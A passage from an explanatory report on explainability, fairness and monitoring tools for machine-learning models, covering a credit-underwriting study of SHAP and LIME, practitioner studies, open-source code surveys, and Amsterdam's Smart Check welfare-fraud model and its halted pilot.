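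| Model | Inputs | AUC | Adverse impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 44 | 0.820 | 0.66 |
| Small neural network | 44 | 0.802 | 0.68 |
| XGBoost | 652 | 0.871 | 0.73 |
| Larger neural network | 652 | 0.860 | 0.81 |

AUC measures accuracy as the chance that the model rates a randomly chosen defaulter as riskier than a randomly chosen person who repaid, so random guessing would score 0.5. For the adverse impact ratio, the researchers set each model's cut-off so that approved applicants had a predicted default rate of 5%.

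The larger models were more accurate and had smaller gaps between the groups, which is some evidence that complex models need not be less fair. But none of the four had gone through lenders' repeated fairness reviews, and lenders have had decades to refine their simple models. The ratio also depends heavily on the cut-off. It rose to 0.80 when the researchers approved everyone with a predicted chance of default below 30% to 40%, a policy few lenders would want.

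### Testing explanations without the right answer

Nobody knows the true reasons for a prediction that combines 652 inputs, so the researchers tested whether the inputs that a tool identified as important behaved as important inputs should.

One test checks a tool's explanation of a refusal by finding a similar applicant. Suppose the tool attributes the refusal to four inputs, such as recent missed payments, high card balances, a short credit history and many recent applications. The researchers find another applicant with nearly the same values for those four and check the model's decision. If the model approves that applicant, something other than the four inputs must have mattered.

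In another test, the researchers changed the named inputs in the applicant's favour and recorded how far her predicted chance of default fell. They compared this fall with the effect of changing randomly chosen inputs, and of changing the inputs most closely correlated with the named ones.

These tests can rank the tools and show whether they beat chance. They cannot establish that a tool found the most important inputs.

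### Reasons for a refusal

Five companies gave four reasons for each of 3,000 applicants whom XGBoost had rated above a 10% chance of default, the cut-off for this task. The researchers added four open-source versions of SHAP and LIME. In the table, "large models" means XGBoost and the larger neural network.

| How the tool chose the four inputs | Lookalikes approved, large models | Change in predicted default, large models | Lookalikes approved, logistic regression | Change in predicted default, logistic regression |
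|---|---|---|---|---|
| SHAP, largest increases in risk | 4% | −4 points | 9% | −7 points |
| LIME | 28% | +1 point | 18% | −12 points |
| At random | 33% | 0 points | 27% | +1 point |

SHAP was clearly better than LIME on the large models. LIME was only slightly better than chance at finding lookalikes, and changing the inputs it identified raised the predicted risk on average. On the logistic regression, the inputs LIME identified affected the prediction more than SHAP's did, but SHAP was still better at finding lookalikes.

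A small difference in how the tools used SHAP also mattered. Two tools ranked inputs by the size of their effect in either direction, so an input that had greatly helped an applicant could appear among the reasons for refusing her. Judging from the averages, the large models approved about a fifth of the lookalikes found with these two tools, compared with 4% of those found with the tools that ranked inputs by how much they raised the risk.

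SHAP succeeded here but was close to random guessing in the experiments by Bilodeau and colleagues, which tested whether it could predict the effect of changing a particular input. In the credit study, a tool only had to name four inputs that mattered more than four drawn from hundreds, most of which hardly matter. The SHAP tools that ranked inputs by increases in risk also passed a harder test, in which the inputs they named mattered more than closely correlated ones. Even so, changing the four inputs they named would have won approval for only 13% of the refused applicants on the large models.

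Tools that passed the tests still gave different reasons. On the large models, two SHAP tools that ranked by increases in risk agreed on an average of 1.8 out of four reasons. Blattner and colleagues say that grouping related inputs, such as payments 30, 60 and 90 days late, removes most such disagreement, but their figures for refusals only weakly support this. With 14 groups, agreement rose to 2.3 out of four. It reached 3.1 only when the researchers sorted every input into four types of loan product, which makes agreement easy.

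The companies also had to suggest changes that could get each applicant approved within a year. The suggestions worked for an average of 80% of applicants on the logistic regression and 36% on XGBoost, where they averaged 62 changes per person. One tool reached 98% on XGBoost, but it suggested 235 changes per person, too many to be of any use to an applicant, and more than a quarter of them were larger than any the researchers had seen in a year of real data. Many of the applicants were far from the cut-off, so no realistic plan may have existed for them.

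### Inputs behind a disparity

Six companies each named the ten inputs that contributed most to the gap between minority and white applicants. The researchers tested these answers by evening out the named inputs across the two groups. For example, if a tool named bankruptcies, they drew extra white applicants until bankruptcies were about equally common in both groups, then recalculated the adverse impact ratio. The table shows how much the ratio rose when they evened out three inputs at once.

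| Model | Three inputs named by a tool | Three random inputs |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | +0.33 | +0.25 |
| Small neural network | +0.27 | +0.25 |
| XGBoost | +0.24 | +0.10 |
| Larger neural network | +0.23 | +0.12 |

Random inputs also produced large gains, because people with more bankruptcies tend to have more missed payments and higher debts. Evening out one input evens out many others, so the gain from evening out bankruptcies comes partly from those other inputs.

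The best tools accounted for both how strongly an input was related to race and how much the model relied on it. When the researchers evened out one input at a time, the inputs chosen by tools that combined SHAP with the link to race beat randomly chosen inputs in 98% of cases. For tools that did not account for the model's reliance on each input, the figure was only 19%. Two of the three tools in the weaker group used versions of the leave-one-out method, which removes or neutralises an input and measures the gap again. Lenders have long used this method on logistic regressions.

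The tools did less well in a second test, in which the researchers changed all ten named inputs in the direction that should have helped minority applicants. On XGBoost, this narrowed the gap between the groups' average predictions for 68% of the answers. But it improved the adverse impact ratio for only 4% of them, and the average ratio fell from 0.63 to 0.51. According to the study's summary, such changes "sizably" reduce disparities. For XGBoost, this holds for average predictions but not for approvals, which are what applicants care about.

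### Changes between years

American banks must also manage the risk that a model is wrong or stops working. For this task, all seven companies named the ten inputs that most affected each model overall. SHAP did well again, and 14 of the 16 sets of answers based on it beat both random and correlated inputs. The two failures were on XGBoost, so a bank would need to test its own version of SHAP before relying on it. Grouping helped much more here than it did for refusals, raising agreement between SHAP tools on the large models from 2.7 inputs out of ten to 8.

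The researchers then ran the models on people who had applied for cards in 2010 and 2015. Accuracy fell only slightly, by 1.4 points of AUC for the large models. Four companies tried to identify which inputs caused the change. To check an answer, the researchers resampled the original data so that the ten inputs a company had named matched the new data, then compared the resulting change in the model with the real one, scoring a perfect match as 100%.

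| How the ten inputs were chosen, large models | Change in average prediction reproduced | Loss of AUC reproduced |
|---|---|---|
| Most important in the original data, by SHAP | 147% | 26% |
| Largest change in distribution | 302% | 36% |
| Largest change in importance | 89% | 71% |
| At random | 4% | 9% |

The second row uses ordinary drift measures, including the population stability index and the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test. The third, which combines explanations with drift monitoring, came closest to the real changes. This modestly supports combining the two checks, but only two sets of answers used that approach, and one of those required data on who had defaulted. The resampled data also changed the spread of the predictions about 12 times as much as the real data did, so the match on accuracy may be partly luck. Blattner and colleagues concluded that the specially designed methods were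 not consistently better than naming the model's most important inputs.

None of this tested whether the tools could detect drift, because the companies already knew that the data came from a different period and had a sample of it to study. A bank with a live model would first have to notice the change.

### Dropping inputs or searching for another model

The makers of integrated toolkits argue that explaining a gap between groups leads to correcting it. The study tested that step through the search for less discriminatory alternatives. In American anti-discrimination law, this term means a model that serves the lender's purpose about as well as the original but with a smaller gap.

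Two companies followed the explanations and recommended dropping the inputs most responsible for the gap. The researchers then retrained the models without those inputs. Another approach kept every input but weighted the people in the training data differently.

Three other methods searched automatically. One, which the researchers built themselves, adds the gap between the groups to the quantity that the model tries to minimise during training:

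$$\text{total penalty}=\text{prediction error}+\lambda\times\text{gap between groups}$$

When λ is zero, training optimizes only for accuracy. Raising λ step by step produces a series of models for the lender to choose from, each with a smaller gap than the last and usually somewhat lower accuracy. The second method combines this with adversarial debiasing, in which a separate model checks for disparities during training and feeds the result back. The third method tries many combinations of inputs and settings without using race, and a compliance team then compares the finished models.

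The table gives the results for XGBoost when the lender approves everyone with a predicted chance of default below 20%. The study describes the models with dropped inputs but gives their values only as points on graphs.

| Route | AUC | Adverse impact ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.871 | 0.73 |
| Dropping inputs, better attempt | Much lower | Somewhat higher |
| Dropping inputs, worse attempt | Lower | No better |
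| Reweighting the training data | Almost unchanged | Almost unchanged |
| Automated search, best results | About 0.85 | About 0.80 |

Overall, the automated searches raised the ratio by roughly 10 points and lowered AUC by about 2.5 points. That drop in AUC means that, of every 1,000 pairs of one defaulter and one person who repaid, the new model would put about 25 more in the wrong order.

Dropping inputs may not have reduced accuracy by more than that. FinRegLab's *Explainability & Fairness in Machine Learning for Credit Underwriting* (2023), a shorter summary of the study, plots both approaches on a graph whose AUC scale runs from 0.855 to 0.870, so the losses from dropping inputs were probably no more than about two points. Unlike the other approach, however, dropping inputs brought the lender little or no benefit.

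The original XGBoost model approved about 56% of minority applicants and 78% of white ones. The fairest model from the first automated search approved 66% of minority applicants and 80% of white ones, compared with 67% and 78% for the second search and 76% and 86% for the third. The third model approved many more people in both groups, so a lender wanting to keep its losses steady would have to tighten the cut-off and might lose some of the gain.

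Some of the newly approved applicants would default, which would harm their credit records as well as the lender. The study reports that false approvals of minority applicants rose by 7, 8 and 16 points. Its error rates may be unreliable, though, because it also reports that false refusals fell by 23 points from 20%, which is impossible.

Dropping inputs probably fails on a large model because the retrained model can use related inputs instead, such as payments 30 and 90 days late in place of those 60 days late. Removing sex as an input can fail for the same reason. An automated search adjusts all the related inputs together.

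Dropping inputs did sometimes improve the logistic regression, partly because the researchers replaced the dropped inputs with others. When one company dropped inputs from its own model, the adverse impact ratio rose substantially and accuracy fell slightly, but the gap in average predictions did not shrink correspondingly.

The comparison also favoured automated search in some ways. The search produced many models to choose from, while each company that dropped inputs offered only one. Because the inputs' names were hidden, the companies could not easily replace a troublesome input with a better one, as lenders did when they began to use the ratio of debt to income instead of income alone. An earlier workshop paper of the same title by Blattner, Stark and colleagues (2022) limits the finding to explanations used "mechanically".

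Even with that limit, the result weakens the makers' case. The better tools could find inputs related to the gap, but knowing those inputs did not lead to a good fix. The approach that worked added a fairness measure to the model's training and needed no explanations. Explanations may still help a lender spot an input that stands in for race, or give a refused applicant reasons for the decision.

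The gains from automated search also largely remained when the researchers tested the alternative models on a new sample with more minority applicants, about 30% compared with 20% before. When they repeated the search on this sample without giving the companies any information about race, reaching the same level of fairness reduced AUC by a further one to two points.

Some lenders avoided methods that use race during training because they feared breaking the rule against treating applicants differently by race. Others let only their compliance teams use these methods, according to FinRegLab. As of 2023, regulators had not said how much accuracy a lender must give up for a fairer model, or what it should do if a model helped one group and hurt another. The study could not settle the second question because it had combined Black and Hispanic applicants into one group.

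## How practitioners use the toolkits

In the credit study, the vendors' own specialists ran the tools. In most companies, the users are data scientists who know these methods less well and have other work to finish. *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (Deng, Balayn and colleagues, 2026) reviews 161 studies, published between 2019 and August 2025, of people who build AI in industry. It finds that toolkit use has grown since 2023, but that knowledge, organisational support and the fit of tools to particular uses have lagged behind.

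Five of the nine authors work at Microsoft Research, and Microsoft develops Fairlearn and the Responsible AI dashboard. Most of their findings about toolkits are unfavorable, but the favorable ones need more checking because of this connection.

Before 2022, researchers often had to introduce participants to tools such as Fairlearn and AI Fairness 360 because many had never heard of them. In studies since 2023, many participants already used such tools, and some adapted SHAP and LIME explanations for their own audiences. But the earlier and later studies recruited different people in different ways, so comparing them can't show how fast adoption grew. Vaast (2025), whom the reviewers cite, made a firmer comparison by interviewing the same 26 practitioners in 2020 and 2023. They thought the industry had come to take AI ethics more seriously, but this doesn't show how many people used the toolkits.

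More than 120 of the 161 papers report that practitioners lack the expertise for this work. More than 120 also report that companies give it lower priority than other AI development, and more than 100 report that the available tools and guidance are too general. These figures count papers, so they don't measure how many companies have each problem.

The reviewers found that companies in finance, human resources and healthcare often formally required fairness testing but rarely provided systematic support or people with the right skills. As a result, a bank could have a fairness report for every model but no one who can interpret the reports.

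Of the 161 papers, 106 used interviews (with 27 participants on average), 28 used surveys and 26 used workshops. Only three used contextual inquiry, which involves observing people at work, and only two ran controlled experiments. Interviews can uncover a workaround that no questionnaire would have asked about, but they can't show how common it is. Surveys can estimate how many people say they do something. To find out whether a toolkit improves decisions, researchers have to compare people who use it with people who don't, and very few have done so.

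### Charts that reassure

Kaur, Nori and colleagues (2020), in *Interpreting Interpretability*, watched data scientists use explanation tools to look for faults. They first interviewed six data scientists at a large technology company about problems in their work. They built those problems into a dataset and a set of questions, and gave both to 11 other people, also at a large technology company.

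The data came from the 1994 American census, and the model predicted whether a person earned more than $50,000. Five participants used SHAP. The other six used Microsoft's InterpretML with a generalised additive model (GAM), which adds up a separate effect for each input that users can plot directly.

| Problem | What there was to notice | Participants who noticed, of 11 |
|---|---|---|
| Missing values | A tenth of the high earners had the average age, 38, filled in, so predictions jumped at 38 | 4 |
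| Duplicate categories | "Federal Employee", "Federal Worker" and "Federal Govt" appeared as three kinds of employer | 1 |
| Redundant inputs | Two columns recorded education, which divided its importance between them | 3 |
| Arbitrary bands | Weekly hours came in broad groups, such as 30–60 | 3 |
| Old data | A model trained on 1994 data may not work today | 10 |
| Too few cases | Explanations of 20 wrong predictions are not enough to improve a model | 8 |

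Kaur and colleagues report that participants noticed 2.5 of the six problems on average (the counts in the table give 2.6). This average overstates how well they did, because the two problems that most people noticed are general cautions that an experienced data scientist could give without studying a chart. On average, participants noticed only one of the four faults planted in the data, even though the questions pointed them to the affected inputs and any expression of confusion or suspicion counted as noticing.

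They were still confident, rating their understanding of the charts at 5.6 out of 7. One participant saw that age 38 had the largest positive effect on income and commented, "Not sure why, but the explanation clearly shows it". Another ran a separate statistical test on age, found that it agreed with SHAP, and concluded that nothing was wrong. The test and the SHAP chart used the same corrupted column, so comparing them could not reveal the error.

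This exercise shows that having the charts was not enough to ensure that people found the faults. It can't show whether the charts made people worse at finding them, because everyone had a tool.

Kaur and colleagues then ran a larger survey with 197 usable responses. They randomly assigned participants to see either the real charts or scrambled ones, which swapped the names of the most and least important inputs. People who saw scrambled charts were less confident that the model was reasonable. But they were not significantly more likely to voice suspicions about the data, the model or the tool, nor were they significantly less willing to release the model. Overall, about two-thirds of participants rated the model favourably for release.

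Each of the four groups had only about 50 people, so the survey could have missed a modest difference. Participants also risked nothing by approving a model that nobody would use, whereas a bank's data scientists might take more care. Still, many gave reasons that would worry a bank, such as intuition from earlier projects or a story they had made up to fit the chart. One person who saw a scrambled chart found it sensible that a college education, a full-time job, marriage and white race indicated a high income.

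At most 5.6% of participants could accurately describe the score shown on any of the three kinds of chart, and about half did not understand it at all. Some also expected the explanation tools to check automatically for social bias, which neither tool did.

People who used the GAM charts read them more accurately and with less mental effort than people who used SHAP. Five of the six authors worked at Microsoft Research, so this result favours their own company's software, although they had registered the comparison in advance. The two tools also explained different models, because calculating SHAP values for the GAM would have taken too much computing. Part of SHAP's disadvantage may come from the more complicated model it explained.

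Participants with more experience of machine learning read the charts better and were less willing to release the model. However, one participant with four years of experience saw no warning signs in scrambled charts.

The study also contains some of the better evidence that explanations can help users find faults. Four of the 11 people in the first exercise noticed the jump at age 38, as did some survey participants, including one with only two months' experience. The models were about 90% accurate on test data, and that figure alone would not have revealed the error. A bank that fills in missing incomes with an average could have the same problem, which a chart of income against score might reveal to someone who asks why the line jumps.

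### Fairness tools in unpractised hands

Users also get fairness measures wrong, though these look simpler than SHAP charts. In a 2022 study, Deng, Nagireddy and colleagues watched 11 practitioners think aloud while using AI Fairness 360 and Fairlearn. They also surveyed 56 people to see how widely the findings applied.

Some participants tried to remove bias by dropping sex from the data, but other inputs related to sex can preserve the gap between men and women. Users can detect this by measuring the gap again with the toolkits, so the mistake matters most when they assume the deletion worked and don't check.

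Other participants changed their problem to suit the toolkit. A bank could do this without noticing. Suppose its model sets interest rates, but the toolkit's examples all compare approvals with refusals. The data scientist might label every rate below 10% as an approval and find no gap between men and women, even if women pay more than men within each category. The measure would be calculated correctly, but it wouldn't capture the difference in interest rates that the bank needed to check.

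Participants also copied example code from the toolkits, which is how most programmers learn a new library and is often sensible. But an example comes with a fairness measure and groups that its developer chose for another purpose, and a user in a hurry may keep both. One participant felt more at ease after seeing a fairness dashboard, but a good result can justify that relief only if the user knows what the dashboard measured.

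*☑ Fairness Toolkits, A Checkbox Culture?* (Balayn, Yurrita and colleagues, 2023) studied how developers handle algorithmic harms. According to a summary by Deng, Balayn and colleagues, which shares an author with the study, many practitioners ran every fairness measure in a toolkit without understanding what each meant or whether it was suitable. They then used the measures they had picked to try to justify calling the model fair.

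The bank could do the same with its lending model by reporting only that approved men and women are equally likely to default, and leaving out the gap in approval rates. This can happen without any intent to deceive, because a data scientist who expects the model to be fair and sees a dozen numbers will find the favourable ones more plausible. A bank can prevent much of this by writing down which measure it will use, and why, before anyone sees the results.

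The person who runs the toolkit often has to explain the results to someone else, and Deng, Balayn and colleagues found that this goes badly too. Data scientists and engineers often have no training in presenting fairness results or SHAP charts to managers and compliance staff, and compliance staff struggle to turn a policy into instructions that an engineer can follow. Scorecards such as Microsoft's are meant for managers and compliance staff. They let a manager see results without opening the dashboard, but they remove much of the detail that might have prompted a question.

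Lack of time makes these problems worse. In several studies, practitioners had to fit their checks into product teams' schedules and assessed bias only superficially. Some feared that the work was becoming a box-ticking exercise. Start-ups found it especially hard to make time for the checks. But Voria and colleagues, whom the reviewers cite, found that fairness testing had become a habit for some developers, especially where the company supported them in learning the tools. The mistakes people make in a first session with a toolkit may therefore become rarer with practice, which can't be observed in a single session.

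### Traces in open-source code

Interviews and surveys depend on what people choose to tell a researcher. Public code records what programmers wrote, including things they might not mention.

A simple search exaggerates the use of fairness tools. *Applications and Challenges of Fairness APIs in Machine Learning Software* (2025) searched the code-sharing site GitHub for projects that mention any of 13 fairness libraries and found 1,885, but only 204 of them (11%) actually used the libraries. Of 62 open-source fairness projects listed in *Exploring the Landscape of Fairness Interventions in Software Engineering* (2025), 20 were actively maintained, so a company that builds its checks on one of the others may have to repair the software itself.

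In *Logging Requirement for Continuous Auditing of Responsible Machine Learning-based Applications*, Foalem, Da Silva and colleagues (2025) looked more closely at the 85 projects mentioned earlier. They chose 20 libraries for explanation, fairness, privacy or security, found public projects that used them, and excluded tutorials, student work and projects with little activity. They then counted each place where the code calls one of the libraries.

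| Purpose | Projects, of 85 | Calls in the code |
|---|---|---|
| Explanation and transparency | 47 | 439 |
| Privacy | 26 | 5,120 |
| Fairness | 14 | 118 |
| Security and safety | 3 | 55 |

Of the projects Foalem and colleagues studied, 16% used fairness tools and 55% used explanation tools. They emphasise that fairness accounts for only 2.1% of the library calls, but the number of projects is a better guide to adoption because one project can call a privacy library thousands of times.

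Only five of the 85 projects served more than one of the four purposes, so at most five combined explanations with fairness checks, even though both kinds of library were free. None of the 20 libraries was a dedicated drift monitor, so the study can't show how many projects used all three checks. Teams may not have needed a second kind of check, or may have found it too much work to combine the tools. The makers of integrated toolkits would favour the second reason, but the code doesn't show which is right.

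The researchers also examined what the projects logged, meaning what the software recorded as it ran. They sampled 340 of 2,937 logging statements.

- 249 recorded no measurement at all, mostly general messages for finding bugs.
- 48 recorded training settings.
- 17 recorded the model's performance.
- 15 recorded the model's learned weights.
- 11 were unclear.

None of these categories covers fairness measures or explanations. Since the sample of 340 logging statements included no records of either, such records probably make up no more than about 1% of all the logging statements. Some teams may have saved these results in notebooks or reports, which a study of logging statements would not cover.

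Foalem and colleagues also wrote to 2,735 people who had contributed to the 85 projects. Only 22 replied, more than half of them researchers. When asked whether their logging supported responsible AI, one answered, "In no way, because the top-down commitment is missing". The replies help to explain the gap in the logs, but a response rate of 0.8% is too low to estimate how common any reason is. Nine people said they put the principle of security and safety into practice, but only three of the 85 projects used a library for it in their code.

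Neither this study nor Nirujan and colleagues' review of 53,925 projects covers private code. Banks and hospitals rarely publish their systems, and a company that pays for Fiddler or watsonx.governance may keep all its fairness results inside that product. Repository studies therefore mainly describe developers who assemble free tools themselves, as Amazon now advises new customers to do.

### Alerts and attention

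Toolkit users may not monitor a model at all once it is live. *Understanding Practitioners Perspectives on Monitoring Machine Learning Systems* (2025), a survey of 91 practitioners in 11 countries, describes an earlier global survey of 188 practitioners in which most models in live use had no monitoring. The immediate problem for those models is that they produce no alerts when something goes wrong.

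Where monitors do run, they can send too many alerts. People who receive many false or repeated alarms tend to develop alert fatigue, paying less attention to all alarms, including the real ones. In separate interviews described in the same paper, 13 practitioners wanted meaningful alerts that did not overload them, settings they could adapt to their own field, and suggestions for what to improve.

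These requests are reasonable, but researchers have not yet met them. *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems in Production* (2026), a review of academic and industry writing, counts 15 sources that report problems with alert quality and thresholds and 19 that address them. Many of the proposed remedies are thresholds, some of which adjust automatically. The review still lists three open problems: alert fatigue, telling real shifts from seasonal ones, and linking a detected shift to its effect on the model or the business.

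A lender may receive more loan applications every December as people pay for Christmas, and the new applicants may have lower incomes than those in the training data. The monitor correctly reports a change, the data scientist investigates and finds nothing wrong, and the same thing happens the next year. If a large local employer closes in the third December, the alert will look just like the harmless ones.

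An integrated system has a clear advantage when a faulty data feed sets off several monitors at once, because it could combine their alerts into one that identifies the feed, whereas separate tools might alert several different people. The review also lists this kind of consolidation as an open problem, so a buyer should not assume that an integrated product does it well.

Researchers can learn from interviews that engineers feel overloaded, but not how many real faults they miss as a result. To measure that, they would need a company's alert records, what staff did about each alert, and a later investigation of which alerts were right. Few companies would want to publish this data, because it would show which warnings they ignored.

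### Whether one dashboard helps

A shared dashboard could prevent some of the errors in these studies. A user who drops sex from the inputs could recalculate the approval gap there and see that it has not closed. A user who wonders about the jump at age 38 could open the underlying records and find suspiciously many people of exactly that age. A shared dashboard also saves time, which practitioners say they lack. Seeing a fairness gap might also give users the warning they need before they look at an explanation.

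An integrated toolkit could also make other errors more likely. Participants in the study by Kaur and colleagues trusted the tools partly because the charts looked transparent and the software was public and popular. A dashboard from a large cloud company has more charts and a better-known name, and it gives users more measures from which to choose a flattering one. When several panels look normal, users may treat them as independent confirmations, as one participant did when their own test agreed with SHAP.

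None of the studies described here compared one dashboard with separate tools, so they cannot establish which effect is larger. Kaur and colleagues tested explanation tools alone, and Deng, Nagireddy and colleagues tested fairness toolkits. The participants who expected explanation software to check for bias might do better with an integrated toolkit, which would include that check, or they might assume the software had already done the checking.

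Deng, Balayn and colleagues call for research on how interventions work together and for studies that follow teams over longer periods. An experiment would need to include sound models as well as flawed ones. Otherwise, participants who rejected every model would score best without having shown better judgement.

The design of the dashboard may matter as much as the number of tools in it. Kaur and colleagues suggest that explanation software should encourage users to slow down and reason, and should let them ask follow-up questions. One of their participants said it was hard to evaluate a tool's output without starting from a hypothesis. A dashboard could have users predict which inputs will matter most before it shows the chart, so that they notice when the result differs from what they expected.

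A bank could test its own staff without waiting for this research. It could copy the lending data, replace the incomes of a tenth of the good borrowers with the average, retrain the model on the altered copy, and ask its usual reviewers whether the model is ready for release. Half of them could use the dashboard and half the separate tools. A test with a handful of reviewers would prove little about dashboards in general, but it would show the bank whether any of them noticed the altered incomes.

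## Models watched in live use

Tests with planted faults show whether reviewers can find those faults, but not what happens when a model passes its checks and starts to affect real people. Independent evidence on that is scarce. *Applied and Filtered* (2026), an audit of five years of decisions in a live public employment system, notes that researchers know little about how such systems behave inside the organisations that run them.

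Three cases are better documented than most. Amsterdam tested a welfare screening model on live applications, American hospitals adopted a sepsis alarm that outsiders later evaluated, and researchers ran surgical risk models on ten years of patient records. None of these compared an integrated toolkit with separate tools.

### Amsterdam's Smart Check

When someone applies for welfare in Amsterdam, a caseworker reads the application and sends suspicious ones to the city's investigators. The investigators can demand bank statements, summon the applicant to city hall or visit her home, and she may have to wait for her money during the investigation. They find no wrongdoing in more than half of these cases. In 2019 the city began to design Smart Check, a model that would take over the caseworker's initial review. The city wanted to investigate fewer people and find problems in a larger share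 of cases, and hoped to save €2.4 million a year.

Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025) tells the project's history. The article's reporters came from MIT Technology Review, the Dutch newspaper Trouw and the investigative newsroom Lighthouse Reports. Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* contains the technical analysis.

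Amsterdam built Smart Check itself, using several of the checks that integrated toolkits combine. The city's *Fairness Handbook* (2022), a guide for its AI projects, combines explanations, counterfactuals, group comparisons, reweighting and a monitoring plan in one sequence, from the first idea to live use. For Smart Check, the city also assessed the effects on privacy and human rights and consulted Deloitte. The project is therefore a test of careful practice, but not of any commercial product.

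### A model that staff could read

Smart Check is an explainable boosting machine, a generalised additive model like the one whose charts Kaur and colleagues tested. The OECD catalogue lists the method under InterpretML. In its simplest form, with 15 inputs, the model is

$$\ln\frac{r}{1-r}=\beta_0+f_1(x_1)+f_2(x_2)+\dots+f_{15}(x_{15})$$

where *r* is the risk score, β₀ is a starting value and each *f* is a curve for one input. To learn the curves, the software fits a very small decision tree to the first input, which corrects a little of the model's error. It does the same for the second input and so on, and repeats the cycle many times. It then adds up all the trees for each input to get that input's curve.

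In an invented example, an applicant starts at −0.10. Her earlier welfare payments add 0.30, her several registered addresses add 0.25, and her savings subtract 0.05. The total of 0.40 converts to a risk score of 0.60. Smart Check marked every application above 0.56 as worth investigating, so it would flag hers. Without the points for her addresses, she would score 0.54 and would not be flagged.

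Such an explanation is exact. Staff can read from the curve how her score would change if she had fewer addresses, which they can't do from a SHAP value for a complex model. But the curve doesn't show whether the number of addresses is a proxy for nationality, as it might be if migrants move house more often.

The city tried to prevent this through its choice of inputs, which included earlier applications and benefits, assets, income, housing and the number of addresses, but not gender, nationality, age or postcode. A council of welfare recipients and their advocates had persuaded the city to use fewer inputs and to drop age. The council still opposed the project, and wrote in March 2022 that the experiment affected citizens' fundamental rights and should stop.

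The training data were a bigger problem. The city used 3,400 past investigations, so the model learned only from people who had already aroused suspicion. More than half had the label "investigation worthy", whereas caseworkers normally flagged about 7% of beneficiaries. The city also admitted that staff had some freedom in applying the label.

This mismatch changes what a score means, because the model learned its scores from a group in which real problems were common. If 7% of ordinary applications have a real problem, and applicants with and without problems otherwise resemble their counterparts in the training data, an applicant who scores 0.56 has only about a 9% chance of a real problem.

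### Choosing which error to equalise

Lighthouse Reports compared Dutch and non-Dutch applicants under the city's first model. The answer to whether the model was fair depended on the measure.

| Measure | Dutch | Non-Dutch |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the group flagged | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Share of flagged people who were wrongly flagged (false discovery rate) | 39.6% | 33.3% |
| Share of the whole group wrongly flagged (false positive share) | 13.7% | 17.7% |
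| Share of blameless people wrongly flagged (false positive rate) | 25.9% | 43.9% |

The model treated non-Dutch applicants worse on three of the four measures and Dutch applicants worse on the fourth, the false discovery rate. The figures imply that 47% of the Dutch cases and 60% of the non-Dutch cases warranted investigation. With base rates this different, the impossibility theorem rules out equal results for the two groups on all four measures at once.

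The city decided to equalise the false positive share. It reasoned that a needless investigation can be stressful or even traumatic, so each group should bear an equal share of that burden. It rejected the false discovery rate as too focused on the efficiency of the predictions and not enough on the overall effect on vulnerable groups.

The choice was also practical, because the city could calculate the false positive share from just the number of applicants and what investigators found about the flagged ones. The false positive rate also requires outcomes for everyone the model didn't flag, which a welfare office, like the bank, doesn't normally have.

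However, an equal false positive share doesn't mean that blameless people in each group face the same risk of a wrongful flag. Blameless people make up 53% of the Dutch cases in the table and 40% of the non-Dutch ones. If the model wrongly flagged 14% of all cases in each group, the city's measure would show no difference, but a blameless Dutch applicant would have a 26% chance of a wrongful flag and a blameless non-Dutch applicant a 35% chance.

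### A correction that passed

Before any live use, the city ran the first model on applications from April 2021 to March 2022. Investigators re-examined the applications it flagged, without consequences for the applicants. The model wrongly flagged non-Dutch applicants 30% more often than Dutch applicants, non-Western nationals almost twice as often as Western nationals, and men 14% more often than women.

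The city also measured its caseworkers in the same way, which few organisations do before replacing people with a model. The caseworkers showed the opposite pattern to the model, wrongly flagging women and Dutch applicants more often. Overall, Lighthouse Reports found the first model more biased against vulnerable groups than the caseworkers.

To correct the model, the city reweighted the training data so that some cases counted more than others. Suppose that 24 of 60 Western cases (40%) warranted investigation, compared with 26 of 40 non-Western cases (65%). If each Western case that warranted investigation counts 1.25 times and each one that didn't counts 0.83 times, the Western rate rises to 50%. Weights of 0.77 and 1.43 lower the non-Western rate to 50%. In the weighted data, nationality no longer predicts the label, so the model gains little from an input that only indicates nationality.

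The method had almost no effect on the large lending model in the credit study, but in Amsterdam it removed most of the bias by nationality. After the correction, Western and non-Western applicants had nearly the same false positive share. The city did not try to correct the bias against men, which remained.

The correction substantially widened the gap in the false discovery rate between Dutch and non-Dutch applicants. It also put full-time parents, whom the first model already wrongly flagged more often than other people, at a greater disadvantage. The city didn't know this because it hadn't compared parents with non-parents. Lighthouse Reports describes such trade-offs as mathematically guaranteed, which is too strong, because a better model can narrow several gaps at once.

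By the spring of 2023, internal tests had shown a 20% improvement in accuracy over caseworkers. The city claimed in *Researchworthiness*, the public entry for Smart Check in the Algorithm Register, that the model treated groups more equally than the existing process on almost all sensitive characteristics, and that it was better than staff at selecting applications to investigate. The entry still contained both claims in September 2025, two years after the pilot, though it listed the algorithm as out of use.

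### The live pilot

The city then piloted the reweighted model on nearly 1,600 incoming applications, this time with real consequences. Lighthouse Reports dates the pilot to June–August 2023, while the city's register entry gives April–July.

The bias reversed. The model wrongly flagged women 22% more often than men, and Dutch applicants more often than non-Dutch ones. It also led to more investigations instead of fewer, and was no better than caseworkers at finding applications with real problems. Members of the team wanted about another year to improve it, but in late November 2023 the city official in charge of social affairs, Rutger Groot Wassink, told the council that he had stopped the pilot. (In Lighthouse Reports' *The Limits of Ethical AI*, the newsroom says that the city shelved the whole project in autumn 2024.)

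The excess of investigations is the easiest result to explain. Lighthouse Reports concludes that the threshold was too low for ordinary applicants, as one would expect of a model trained on such suspicious cases. The city could have raised the threshold.

The reversal is harder to explain. Overcorrection might account for the results by nationality, because the reweighting had targeted nationality. It can't so easily account for the results by sex, because the reweighted model still disadvantaged men on the earlier applications and then disadvantaged women in the pilot. Something else must have differed, such as the mix of applicants or the way investigators judged them. The city had also found the new pattern among its caseworkers, but this doesn't establish which explanation is right.

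Chance is another possible explanation. Suppose half of the 1,600 applicants were women, and the model wrongly flagged 10% of the men and 12.2% of the women. The women's rate would be 22% higher, but the 95% interval for the gap would run from about −1 to 5 percentage points, so there might be no real gap. If the model wrongly flagged 30% of the men and 36.6% of the women, the interval would run from 2 to 11 points, and chance would be a poor explanation. The city didn't need to settle this to stop. Its project manager, Paul de Koning, said the city could not "definitely" say the model was not discriminating, and the model had also failed on efficiency.

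| Problem | How it came to light |
|---|---|
| First model wrongly flagged more non-Dutch and non-Western applicants | Before the pilot, when investigators re-examined flagged applications |
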